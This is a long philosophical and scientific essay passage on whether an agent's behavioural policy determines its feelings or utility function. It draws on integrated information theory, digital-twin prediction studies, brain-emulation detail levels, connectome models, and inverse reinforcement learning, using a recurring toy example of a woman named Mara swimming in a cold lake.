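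People with asymbolia behave very differently from other people, so asymbolia is not a case of one policy with two feelings. It would look like one only if an experimenter recorded just the answer to "Does this hurt?". Grahek and Klein's dispute is also partly about behaviour. If the patients have stopped caring about their bodies in general, they should be indifferent to threats that cause no pain, such as a raised fist, and doctors have reported this in some patients. Recording more rows of the policy can therefore provide evidence for one account over the other. It may not settle how unpleasant the pinprick is, since a patient who does not care about an unpleasant sensation could act just like one who finds it neutral.

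The evidence on *covert awareness* comes from people with severe brain injuries. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien and colleagues, 2024) reports on 241 patients who showed no visible response to spoken commands. Researchers asked them to perform mental tasks, such as imagining a movement, while recording their brain activity with functional MRI, EEG (electrodes on the scalp) or both. The recordings showed that about a quarter of these patients were following the instructions. The test also missed most of the patients who could follow commands at the bedside, so a negative result is weak evidence that someone is unaware.

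At the bedside, a patient who is imagining tennis and a patient with no awareness may behave identically. Whether they share a policy depends on where we draw the agent boundary. If actions are movements of the body, their policies may well be the same. If the boundary surrounds only the parts of the brain that make decisions, imagining tennis is an internal action and the policies differ. The policies also differ with the boundary at the skin if voltages on the scalp count as output. An EEG machine measures those voltages, much as Putnam's scientists measured V-waves. The policies therefore appear to match only because the boundary is too far out or the list of outputs is too short. The tennis test also detects awareness but not valence, since a patient who can imagine tennis on request may be content, bored or in agony.

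### The unfolding argument

*Integrated information theory* (IIT) gives another reason to think that the same policy can go with different feelings. According to IIT, a system's experience depends on how its parts affect one another, and a quantity called Φ measures how far they form an integrated whole. Under IIT, a *feedforward* network, in which signals travel in only one direction, has a Φ of zero and no experience. A *recurrent* network, in which signals can return to where they started, may have a Φ above zero and some experience.

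An engineer can turn a recurrent network into a feedforward one with the same outputs. Suppose a recurrent network models the Mara who keeps an estimate of how often her stove fails and corrects it every morning. It has one unit that stores the estimate and feeds it back to itself. To unfold the network over three mornings, the engineer builds three units in a row. The first holds the starting estimate of 1/2. The second takes that number and the first morning's result and computes 1/3. The third takes 1/3 and the second morning's result and computes 1/2. The estimates are the same as the recurrent network's, but no unit affects itself.

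Unfolding works for any fixed number of steps, though *Consciousness* (2014) notes that the feedforward network usually needs many more units. If one step of Mara's brain lasts a millisecond, unfolding an hour of it takes 3.6 million copies of every neuron. Such a network would be wildly impractical to build, but it would still be far smaller than the lookup table, because the number of copies grows linearly with time while the number of rows grows exponentially.

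*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives a small example of three systems that count eight coins before opening a tollbooth. All three have the same input-output function, but one has a rich causal structure, another has a simpler structure and a lower Φ, and the third, which is feedforward, has none. So if IIT is true, step 3 is true too.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, argue against integrated information theory (IIT) by comparing a conscious recurrent network with a feedforward network that gives the same reports about its experiences. An experimenter who accepts the feedforward network's reports must reject IIT, because the theory implies that this network has no experiences. If they don't accept those reports, they have no better behavioural grounds for accepting the recurrent network's, and so can't test IIT by behaviour. Doerig and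 colleagues conclude that theories tying consciousness to causal structure are "either false or outside the realm of science".

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, reply that the problem is much wider. In their account, a theory uses the data from an experiment to predict what the subject experiences, and the experimenter infers the experience from the same data, usually from the subject's report. The theory fails when the inferred experience is not among those it predicts. Suppose a theory uses a scan to predict that Mara feels cold, and she says she does. If she were replaced with a system that says the same things but works differently inside, the inference would stay the same while the prediction could change, so the two will disagree in some case. Any minimally informative theory whose predictions are independent of the reports is therefore false before anyone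 runs an experiment.

A theory can avoid this problem by making its predictions depend strictly on the reports, but then the two could never disagree, so nobody could falsify the theory. Kleiner and Hoel attribute the problem to the field's reliance on reports, not to IIT in particular. Their explanation removes a special objection to IIT but doesn't provide a way to test it.

Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, claims to prove that no such replacements exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that the dilemma affects functionalist theories too. If swapping in the shortest program with the same outputs changes a theory's prediction, there is a mismatch. If it never does, the prediction depends only on the outputs and the theory is trivial. A functionalist theory that avoids the mismatch may therefore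 be trivial.

Other critics argue that brain measurements count as evidence alongside behaviour, and that a theory that does well on ordinary people could earn enough trust for scientists to apply it to unusual systems. This resembles Putnam's argument about cadmium in the Sun. But Putnam relied on brains that worked like ours, whereas an unfolded brain differs from ours in the very respect in dispute. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) add in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that, under IIT, experience has no effect on what anyone says. IIT's supporters would then have no reason to trust reports of experience, although the theory's axioms rest on them. This is a serious objection to IIT, but it does not show that the feedforward twin feels anything.

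### What the encoding needs under each theory

If behaviourism is true, Mara's policy and history determine how she feels, and her table-driven double feels the cold too. The encoding then needs no agent state, but someone still has to find the function h that maps policies and histories to feelings. Putnam remarks that behaviourists never carried out even one of their translations of mental language.

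If functionalism is true, the encoding must contain the organisation that produces the policy. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that, on the computational version, whatever preserves the algorithm preserves consciousness. The Mara who counts stove failures and the Mara who corrects an estimate have the same policy but different algorithms. Whether they could feel different depends on which parts of an algorithm play the roles of pleasure and pain. Functionalism alone does not specify those parts, or how much detail of the brain the model needs. On Lewis's version, the encoding must also include facts about the population Mara belongs to.

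If a causal-structure theory is true, even the usual description of the agent state may leave out something that experience depends on. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) points out that two systems can go through the same internal states in the same order and still differ in integrated information, because their parts interact differently. The same rule then describes how the agent state updates in both systems, so to distinguish them the encoding would also have to record which physical parts act on which. Under such a theory, a silicon chip with the same causal structure as Mara's brain would have her experience, but an ordinary computer running a simulation of that brain might have none.

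A modeller can still learn a good deal about Mara's feelings from what she does and says. *Consciousness* accepts that behaviour gives a good first guess about consciousness in people and other evolved organisms. If Mara has an ordinary human brain, the modeller can assume that her shivering and complaints go with much the same feelings as other people's. But that is an assumption about her agent state, and it could be badly wrong after an injury like those of Bodien's patients.

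## How much of the brain the model must contain

How much of the brain a model must contain depends on its purpose. A modeller might want to predict what people typically choose, what Mara in particular chooses, or how she would respond to a situation unlike any on record. The modeller might also want to reproduce how she feels. Some models already predict choices fairly well without representing any part of the brain.

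### Typical choices

In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues modelled human choice by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained on large amounts of text. They used Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in plain language, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. In some experiments, participants choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. Others test memory or decisions that take several steps.

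Centaur is a policy because, at each step, it takes the text of the experiment so far, including everything the participant has done, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. Binz and colleagues trained it on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. The score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. In the 2024 preprint, Centaur scored 0.44, which means it typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64% (e^−0.44). Ordinary Llama scored 0.58 (56%), and a set of specialised psychological models scored 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

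Some tests used experiments from outside the training data. One changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, and Centaur scored 0.51 against 0.61 for the specialised model. Another added a third slot machine to a task with two, and Centaur scored 0.42 against 0.98. This was a small change, because Psych-101 already contained tasks with more than three machines. Binz and colleagues also tested logical reasoning, which they had deliberately kept out of the training data. Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92, so the typical probability assigned to the person's actual answer rose only from 15% with Llama to 19% with Centaur.

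When Centaur simulated a task using its own earlier choices as the history, its runs covered much the same range of strategies as people's do. It therefore captures the variation in a population, not just an average person. It can adjust to Mara once she has made some choices in an experiment, but it has no information about anything else she has done.

Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal states predicted the brain activity of 94 people during one of the tasks better than Llama's did. But this method finds any information in the model that correlates with brain activity, and Centaur and the brain could process that information quite differently.

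*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that regularities in the training data may contribute to Centaur's apparent success. For example, if people in some experiment mostly repeat their last choice, a model can predict them by copying that choice and ignoring the task. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critique of treating prediction as explanation, credits Centaur with bringing many experiments into one format and sparing researchers the work of designing a model. But nobody chose Centaur's mechanism, so a good score doesn't reveal what that mechanism is. This is acceptable for someone who only wants to predict typical choices in familiar kinds of task.

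### One person's choices

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults about their lives for around two hours each. They then gave a language model each person's transcript and told it to answer questions as that person would. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and also gives the model the person's answers to other surveys. The main test is the General Social Survey, which asks about politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

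Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) released *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for building such *digital twins*. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), it covers 2,058 Americans and includes personality tests, cognitive tests and economic choices. In an initial test, the twins' answers were 72% accurate, which is 88% of the accuracy people achieve when they answer the same questions again.

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how they felt about algorithms in hiring and whether they would share a particular news article. They scored the twins in two main ways. Closeness is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If Mara answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, closeness is 0.833. Correlation measures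 whether the people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers.

| Information given to the model | Same answer, Park and colleagues | Closeness, Peng and colleagues | Correlation, Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 35% | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None about the individual | 59.3% | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Age, sex, politics and other demographics | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.145 |
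| Long self-reports | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | – | – |

In the second row, the result for Park and colleagues comes from always choosing the sample's most common answer, and the result for Peng and colleagues comes from a language model given the same instructions for every person.

The headline figure for such models is usually their accuracy divided by people's own consistency. On that measure, Park and colleagues' model scores 92% (72.8/79.5), but guessing the most common answer would score 75% without any information about the individual. It is fairer to say that self-reports close about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and the person's own retest, which is still a good result.

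The results from Peng and colleagues are much weaker. Using hundreds of answers from each person improved closeness by only 0.002 over using demographics, which could be chance. The correlation did improve, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve while closeness barely changes. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from full records might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point on average, but only the twins built from full records put the two people in the right order.

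Correlations from different studies may also measure different things. Peng and colleagues point out that the original study by Park and colleagues correlated answers across questions for each person. A twin could score well on this measure by giving typical answers, without using any information about the individual. Correlating answers across people separately for each question removes this advantage.

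Better language models may not be enough to fix the weaker results. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.232. Centaur did worse than GPT as a starting point, possibly because it is built on an older Llama model. *Synthetic Personalities* reports a similar finding from the 2026 benchmark Psych-201, where telling an ordinary chat model whom to imitate did not improve predictions of individuals.

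The type of question probably matters more. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games for real money, deciding how much to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. The average error was 0.27 for models given only demographics and 0.29 for models given interviews and surveys, compared with 0.21 for people's own retests. The people and the language model were the same as in the survey, so the interview helped predict people's opinions but not their choices with money, which are closer to what a decision strategy contains.

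None of this shows that predicting Mara requires a model of her brain. The interview transcripts average about 6,500 words, or roughly 40,000 bits at 1 bit per letter, so the models may have too little information about each person. Years of records of Mara's actual mornings might be enough to predict her next one very well.

### New situations

Records of past behaviour help less when the situation is new. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the person's style and opinions, but the diary holds far less information than the person's brain, so if someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up.

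Peng and colleagues' twins had a related weakness. People tend to stick with the default option, and the twins did too in a classic experiment on this effect, but not in a newly designed one. This is probably because the language model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment.

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model that only matches outputs a *simulation*, and one that matches them by reproducing the internal causes an *emulation*. They take the distinction from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, who put it in mathematical terms. A system has a state x, an input I and an output O:

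x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X and rules F and G simulates the system if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. In Mara's case, a simulation reproduces her policy, and an emulation also reproduces how her agent state changes.

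This definition is less strict than it looks. The Mara who counts stove failures has a state (n, k), and the Mara who corrects an estimate has a state (n, p). For any given n, each k corresponds to exactly one p, and the two change in step, so each Mara emulates the other under this definition. But the drug that doubles every correction affects only the second Mara, so a model meant to predict the drug's effects must include the corrections.

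An emulation doesn't have to follow the original exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original do different things. They suggest accepting a copy whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a copy behaves as the original might have.

### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail. At level 1 the model contains only high-level information processing, as in classic AI programs, and at level 11 it contains the quantum interactions within and between molecules. Most of the debate concerns the levels in the middle, each of which adds something to the one before:

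- Level 4 tracks when each neuron fires and the changing state of its synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another.
- Level 5 adds ion channels, voltages and currents, along with the chemical modulation of each cell.
- Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the substances involved in metabolism.
- Level 7 adds the concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes.

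In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, experts generally favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought less detail might be enough, and two thought an early emulation might need some elements from levels 8 and 9. John Fiala, who proposed the original list, thought capturing an individual brain would require at least level 4 and probably level 6 or deeper.

These estimates assume *scale separation*, meaning that what happens above some level doesn't depend on the finer details below it. Computers have this property, since one can predict what a program does without tracking every electric current, but turbulent fluids don't. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain lacks it too. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision, so in at least some circumstances a model can ignore only details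 smaller than a single neuron.

The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop, criticises the approach in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He says the document focuses almost entirely on scanning the brain's structure and does not address *system identification*, which means working out how an unknown component turns inputs into outputs. He considers that problem fundamental to deciding how much detail an emulation needs. If he is right, the poll is better evidence of what experts expected in 2007 than of the detail an emulation needs.

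We also learn little about feeling from the poll. Sandberg and Bostrom have separate success criteria for an emulation that behaves like a typical member of its species, one that resembles a particular individual, and one that has the same kind of experiences as the original. They set the last criterion aside because of its conceptual difficulties, and say it isn't obvious how far meeting the others would guarantee it.

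### Worm, fly and mouse

A *connectome* is a map of which neurons connect to which. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how far researchers had got by September 2025 in mapping animal brains and building working models from those maps.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped | Simulated | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | The whole nervous system | 136 neurons with ion channels, in a simulated body | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
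| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | The whole brain | About 127,000 simple neurons, without a body | Activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.2% of the brain | About 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex | Neural responses to moving stripes |

The fly result is the best evidence that wiring can explain much of what a brain does. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, built the model with others in 2024. It is roughly a level 4 model, in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The strength of each connection comes from the number of synapses in the connectome, and its sign depends on whether the first neuron excites or inhibits others. The researchers fitted only one number, an overall scale for synaptic strength. They set it so that activating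 sugar-sensing neurons produced a realistic response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart.

They then compared the model with experiments on real flies, including some in which researchers silenced particular neurons or switched them on with light. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct. A model like Centaur could not be tested this way, because it contains no neurons to silence.

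A model can reproduce a fly's movements without copying its wiring. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to control it by imitating real flies. The simulated fly walks, flies and makes rapid turns, but nobody would expect it to show what happens when a particular neuron in a real fly stops working.

The worm's connectome has been available since 1986, yet researchers still can't reproduce its full range of behaviour, which suggests that a model needs more than the wiring. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated the worm's neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that worms rely especially heavily on this kind of signalling, so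 the finding may not carry over fully to larger animals.

Wiring also varies between individuals. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex, yet the worms behave in broadly similar ways. A model of typical worm behaviour may therefore not need every connection to be right. It is still unclear whether these differences explain why one worm behaves differently from another.

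Researchers have reproduced neural activity in parts of the mouse cortex, but not the mouse's behaviour. They are even further from reproducing a human brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Simulations approaching the size of a human brain have run on large computers, but they used simplified neurons and were tests of whether the hardware could run a simulation that large.

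### What the wiring leaves out

An electron microscope shows where neurons touch, but it shows little about the chemicals they release, the receptors they carry, or the ion channels that determine how easily they fire. Connectomes also often miss gap junctions, through which current passes directly from one cell to another. Researchers can fill in some of this from other experiments, as Shiu and colleagues did when they assigned each fly neuron a likely neurotransmitter.

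*Neuromodulators* are chemicals that change how neurons respond to their other inputs, often across many cells at once. They include dopamine, serotonin and many neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules. The fly model treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as exciting the neurons they connect to, and leaves out all other effects of neuromodulation. It still predicts the feeding circuit well, probably because the path from tasting sugar to extending the mouthpart is short and fast.

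Other behaviour depends on slower changes in the animal. Hungry flies often choose cooler places, while well-fed ones prefer warmth. After a female mates, proteins from the male's seminal fluid make her reject other males for a while and lay more eggs. A connectome doesn't record whether a fly is hungry or has just mated, so a model containing only the connectome would predict the same choices regardless of these changes.

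Feeling seems to depend on such chemical conditions too. The brain makes its own opioids, including enkephalins and dynorphins, which act on the same family of receptors as morphine. Morphine can make severe pain bearable within minutes, and naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, can reverse the effect just as quickly. Neither drug has time to rewire the brain, so a brain with the same wiring can be in very different hedonic states.

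A toy example shows how a connectome could be enough for some of Mara's behaviour and not for her feelings. Suppose that the cold lake produces a signal c = 4 from her skin, which reaches two groups of neurons through connections of strength 1. One group makes her gasp and the other makes the cold unpleasant. Only the second group has opioid receptors, and m is the opioid level:

gasp = c,  unpleasantness = c / (1 + m)

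When m is 0, both groups have an activity of 4. When m is 1, the activity behind the unpleasantness falls to 2, while the activity behind the gasp stays at 4. The connectome gives the strength of both connections, but not the value of m or which neurons have the receptors. A model built from the connectome alone would predict the gasp correctly every morning but get the unpleasantness wrong whenever m was above 0.

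If the unpleasantness also affected whether Mara stayed in the water, the model would get some of her behaviour wrong as well as her feelings. Wiring models have so far reproduced mostly fast responses that depend little on the animal's chemical condition, whereas feelings probably depend on it a great deal.

A model can include chemistry without tracking every molecule. Adding one number and a list of receptors fixes the model in the toy example, and if scale separation holds in a real brain, a few numbers for each region might similarly stand in for billions of molecules. But someone who takes morphine for weeks usually needs more of it for the same relief, partly because the cells adapt, and reproducing this would require at least some variables for the adaptation. Lumping different chemicals together is also risky, since opioids and dopamine may contribute differently to enjoying something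 and wanting it.

Such a model might predict feelings without having any, depending on which theory of mind is true. Researchers currently lack the measurements to build one even for a mouse. Sensors can track enkephalins, dynorphins, oxytocin and several other signalling chemicals in the mouse brain, but chemical analysis has found 500 to 850 peptides there, about half of them classical neuropeptides. Zanichelli and colleagues say that it is still unresolved which biological details are necessary, and that only experiments can settle the question.

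### Signals from the body

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that accurate behaviour requires only the brain and some parts of the body. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts still disagree about whether an emulation should cover the entire body, and list hormones among the things that could be necessary.

Mara's swim suggests why the body matters for feeling. The cold water makes her body release adrenaline, her heart pounds, and her temperature starts to fall. Afterwards the stove feels wonderful because she is cold, but the same heat would be unpleasant if she had a fever. A model of her brain without information about her temperature could not tell these cases apart.

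The model doesn't need a complete heart or liver, because her brain would presumably respond in the same way if a simple program sent it the signals it normally receives from her body. The program must be more complicated if it runs for longer, since a few minutes in the lake involve fewer bodily processes than a pregnancy or a long illness.

The brain model has to receive the body's signals and contain whatever they act on. A nerve signal from the skin arrives at particular neurons, and a connectome can show where it goes next. A hormone reaches the brain through the blood and affects the cells that have receptors for it. Without those receptors in the model, the hormone level would have no effect.

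### The least detail for each target

The evidence is strongest for typical choices and weakest for feeling, since nobody has yet tested an emulation for what it feels.

| Target | Least detail it plausibly needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Typical choices in familiar kinds of task | No brain, only a description of the task and records of many people's choices | Binz and colleagues predicted new participants better than specialised models did |
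| One person's opinions | No brain, only a long interview or survey | Park and colleagues came within 7 percentage points of people's own consistency |
| One person's choices | Perhaps no brain, but more or better records than an interview provides | Interviews did not improve predictions in economic games, and Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.2 across a wider range of outcomes |
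| Responses to new situations | For small changes to a task, no brain. For drugs or injuries, a mechanism detailed enough to include what they act on | Centaur coped with altered tasks, and the fly model predicted the effects of silencing neurons |
| Feeling | Wiring, receptors, neuromodulators and signals from the body, roughly levels 5 to 6, possibly in summary form. More if feeling depends on physical causal structure | Indirect: opioid drugs change how pain feels without changing the wiring |

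## Whether a policy determines a utility function

Even if Mara's policy doesn't determine her feelings, it might still determine her goals. Decision theorists use *representation theorems* to derive a utility function from choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s, using the first four axioms on Bowling and colleagues' list: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy all four chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function u.

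This function is unique except for its scale and its zero. Any other function that fits the same preferences has the form

v = a × u + b, with a > 0

so the choices fix only the ratios between differences. For Mara, the gap between swimming and bed is 3 − 1 = 2, and the gap between a swim with a working stove and a swim without one is 3 − (−2) = 5. The ratio is 0.4, which is her break-even risk, and it is the same for every a and b.

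Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives the probabilities a person acts on, along with a utility function, from choices between acts whose results depend on uncertain events, such as whether the stove lights. It requires that how much Mara likes a warm stove doesn't depend on which event made it warm. Otherwise a strong liking and a high probability could have the same effect on her choices.

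Mara's policy contains much of this information, because it has rows in which someone offers her a gamble and she accepts or declines. But nobody can offer her some kinds of history, such as a morning on which nobody offers her anything.

People also break the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais devised the standard test of independence in 1953, and its usual form has two choices:

- a certain 1 million, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing;
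- an 11% chance of 1 million, or a 10% chance of 5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first case and the chance of 5 million in the second. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u(5 million), and the second implies the opposite. No utility function over sums of money is consistent with both choices.

These people aren't obviously making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, recount an experiment on this problem by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after the experimenters argued for one side. A modeller could still fit a utility function to these choices by counting "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a worse outcome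 than plain nothing. But a modeller who may redescribe outcomes freely can make almost any choices fit, and then we learn very little from the existence of a utility function.

Even if Mara met every axiom, the theorem would assign utilities only to whole histories. Her swimming mornings get a utility of 3, but the theorem doesn't determine how much of that comes from the lake and how much from the stove. Anyone interested in how she feels from moment to moment needs that division.

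### Four ways to reward the same swim

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, present it as a way to learn a skill from an expert and to find out what a natural system is optimising. They say the main difficulty is that a large set of reward functions fits any observed policy. A reward of zero for everything always fits, since every policy then does equally well.

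Here are Mara's original rewards with three alternatives.

| Reward function | Enters the lake | Warms up | Stays cold (stove out) | Stays in bed | Total, usual swim | Total, bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2 | +5 | 0 | +1, then 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 less at every step | −12 | −5 | −10 | −9, then −10 | −17 | −19 |
| 4 more on entering the water, 4 less on leaving it | +2 | +1 | −4 | +1, then 0 | 3 | 1 |
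| Every sign reversed, with a planner that minimises | +2 | −5 | 0 | −1, then 0 | −3 | −1 |

On all four rows, Mara swims but turns back when the risk of a dead stove passes 40%. If we read the numbers as feelings, though, they describe four different people. The original Mara puts up with the cold to get to the stove. With 10 less at every step, she is miserable all her life, and swimming is the least bad part of it. On the third row, she enjoys the water more than the stove. On the last row, she enjoys the water, suffers by the stove, and always picks the morning with the lowest total.

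Subtracting 10 from each reward leaves her choice unchanged only because both mornings have two steps. If the model stopped after one step on mornings in bed, the totals would be −17 for getting up and −9 for staying in bed, so she would stay in bed. Choices that affect how long the agent collects rewards can therefore reveal something about the constant. Choices between mornings of equal length provide no evidence about it, and so none about where good feeling turns into bad or whether feeling has a natural zero.

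### Shaping

The third row is an instance of a general rule. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *reward shaping*, in which a programmer gives a learning system extra rewards to guide it. The programmer first assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each situation. The new reward for a step from situation s to situation s′ is

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

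In Mara's case, Φ is 4 in the water and 0 everywhere else. She gains 4 when she gets in and loses 4 when she gets out, so her total for the morning stays the same. If she kept the 4 on getting out, she could jump in and out all morning to collect it again and again, and that bonus would change her policy.

Ng and colleagues proved that shaping never changes which policies are best. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the rewards could alter which policies are best, except multiplying them all by a positive number.

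Within one known environment, far more reward functions fit the policy. If all we know is that Mara swims when the stove is sure to work, warming up could be worth anything above +3. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which reward functions each kind of evidence leaves possible, even with unlimited data. This table gives four of the paper's results, leaving aside rewards for steps that can never occur.

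| What the observer knows | What stays open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Which actions are best in each situation | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| How often she takes each action, if costlier mistakes are rarer | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action |
| Her preferences between all gambles over whole mornings | Scale, and shaping that gives every starting point the same potential |
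| How often she prefers one stretch of a morning to another, for any two stretches | Nothing |

It may seem odd that an agent who makes mistakes reveals more than one who doesn't. The second row assumes that Mara is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that the odds of one action over another grow exponentially with the difference in value:

P(swim) = e^(β × 3) / (e^(β × 3) + e^(β × 1))

β measures how reliably she chooses the better option. If β is 1, she swims on 88% of mornings. If warming up were worth +6 instead of +5, she would swim on 95%. We can therefore learn about the size of the gap from how often she lapses, which we couldn't do if she never lapsed.

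The second row also leaves open how reward is divided between the outcomes of an action. If the stove lights on 80% of mornings, going to it is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 on average. It would be worth the same if a lit stove gave 0 and a dead one gave +20, and Mara's habits would be identical. The averages differ only if the failure rate changes. At 50%, they are 2.5 and 10.

The third row of the table is the representation theorem in this setting. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between gambles determine the utility of whole histories up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, as von Neumann and Morgenstern claimed, but that shaping can still change how reward is distributed among the steps. Even if we knew every gamble between mornings that Mara would accept, we could not tell whether her reward for the cold water was −2 or +2.

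For many purposes, this ambiguity doesn't matter. An observer who only wants to know what Mara will do in the same environment can use any reward function that gives the right policy. Skalse and colleagues therefore ask how much ambiguity is acceptable for each use of a reward function. Almost none is acceptable if the rewards are interpreted as feelings.

### A planner for every reward

The last of Mara's four reward functions changes how she gets from rewards to actions as well as the rewards themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann call this link the *planner*. It is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and it contains all of a person's rationality, mistakes and biases. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy π if

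p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy π and the environment, which sets aside the difficulty of collecting data. The observer still has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R.

A policy π alone does not rule out any reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function it is given and always returns π is compatible with all of them.

The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a thing, and consider three pairs that nobody would accept as a description of a person:

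- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner returns π regardless. Mara wants nothing and swims because swimming is built into her.
- The reward is 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Mara's only wish at each moment is to do what she is about to do.
- The reward is −1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Mara thwarts herself at every step.

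All three are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be. Take the shortest program that outputs the true planner and reward. One more line, which applies the planner to the reward, turns it into a program for π. Another short line turns π into any of the three pairs above. In symbols, where K is complexity and c is the length of the added lines,

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(true pair) + c

The reversed pair (−p, −R) is just as hard to exclude. The planner −p reverses the reward it receives and then does what p would do, so if (p, R) is compatible with Mara's policy, (−p, −R) is too. Describing the reversed pair takes only two extra minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish what Mara wants from its opposite.

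This leaves open the possibility that the true pair is equally simple, but Armstrong and Mindermann think it is more complex. A reasonable account of a person has to include how strong each bias is, and they argue that this information isn't in the policy. In one anchoring experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security number changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to quantify this effect for each person and product. It would also have to count the effect as a mistake, and cultures and individuals disagree about whether it is one.

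That last step is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. The other steps depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true pair has the code "0" and every other pair has a very long code. But the proof requires only that the extra lines are short, which holds in ordinary languages, so I don't think this dependence weakens the result much.

A more serious objection is that the reversed pair only changes the notation. If "reward" means a number in a model, maximising R is the same as minimising −R, and no prediction depends on the sign. This is right, so the ambiguity doesn't matter for forecasting behaviour. But it also means that behaviour can't determine the sign, so reading +5 as pleasure requires a further assumption.

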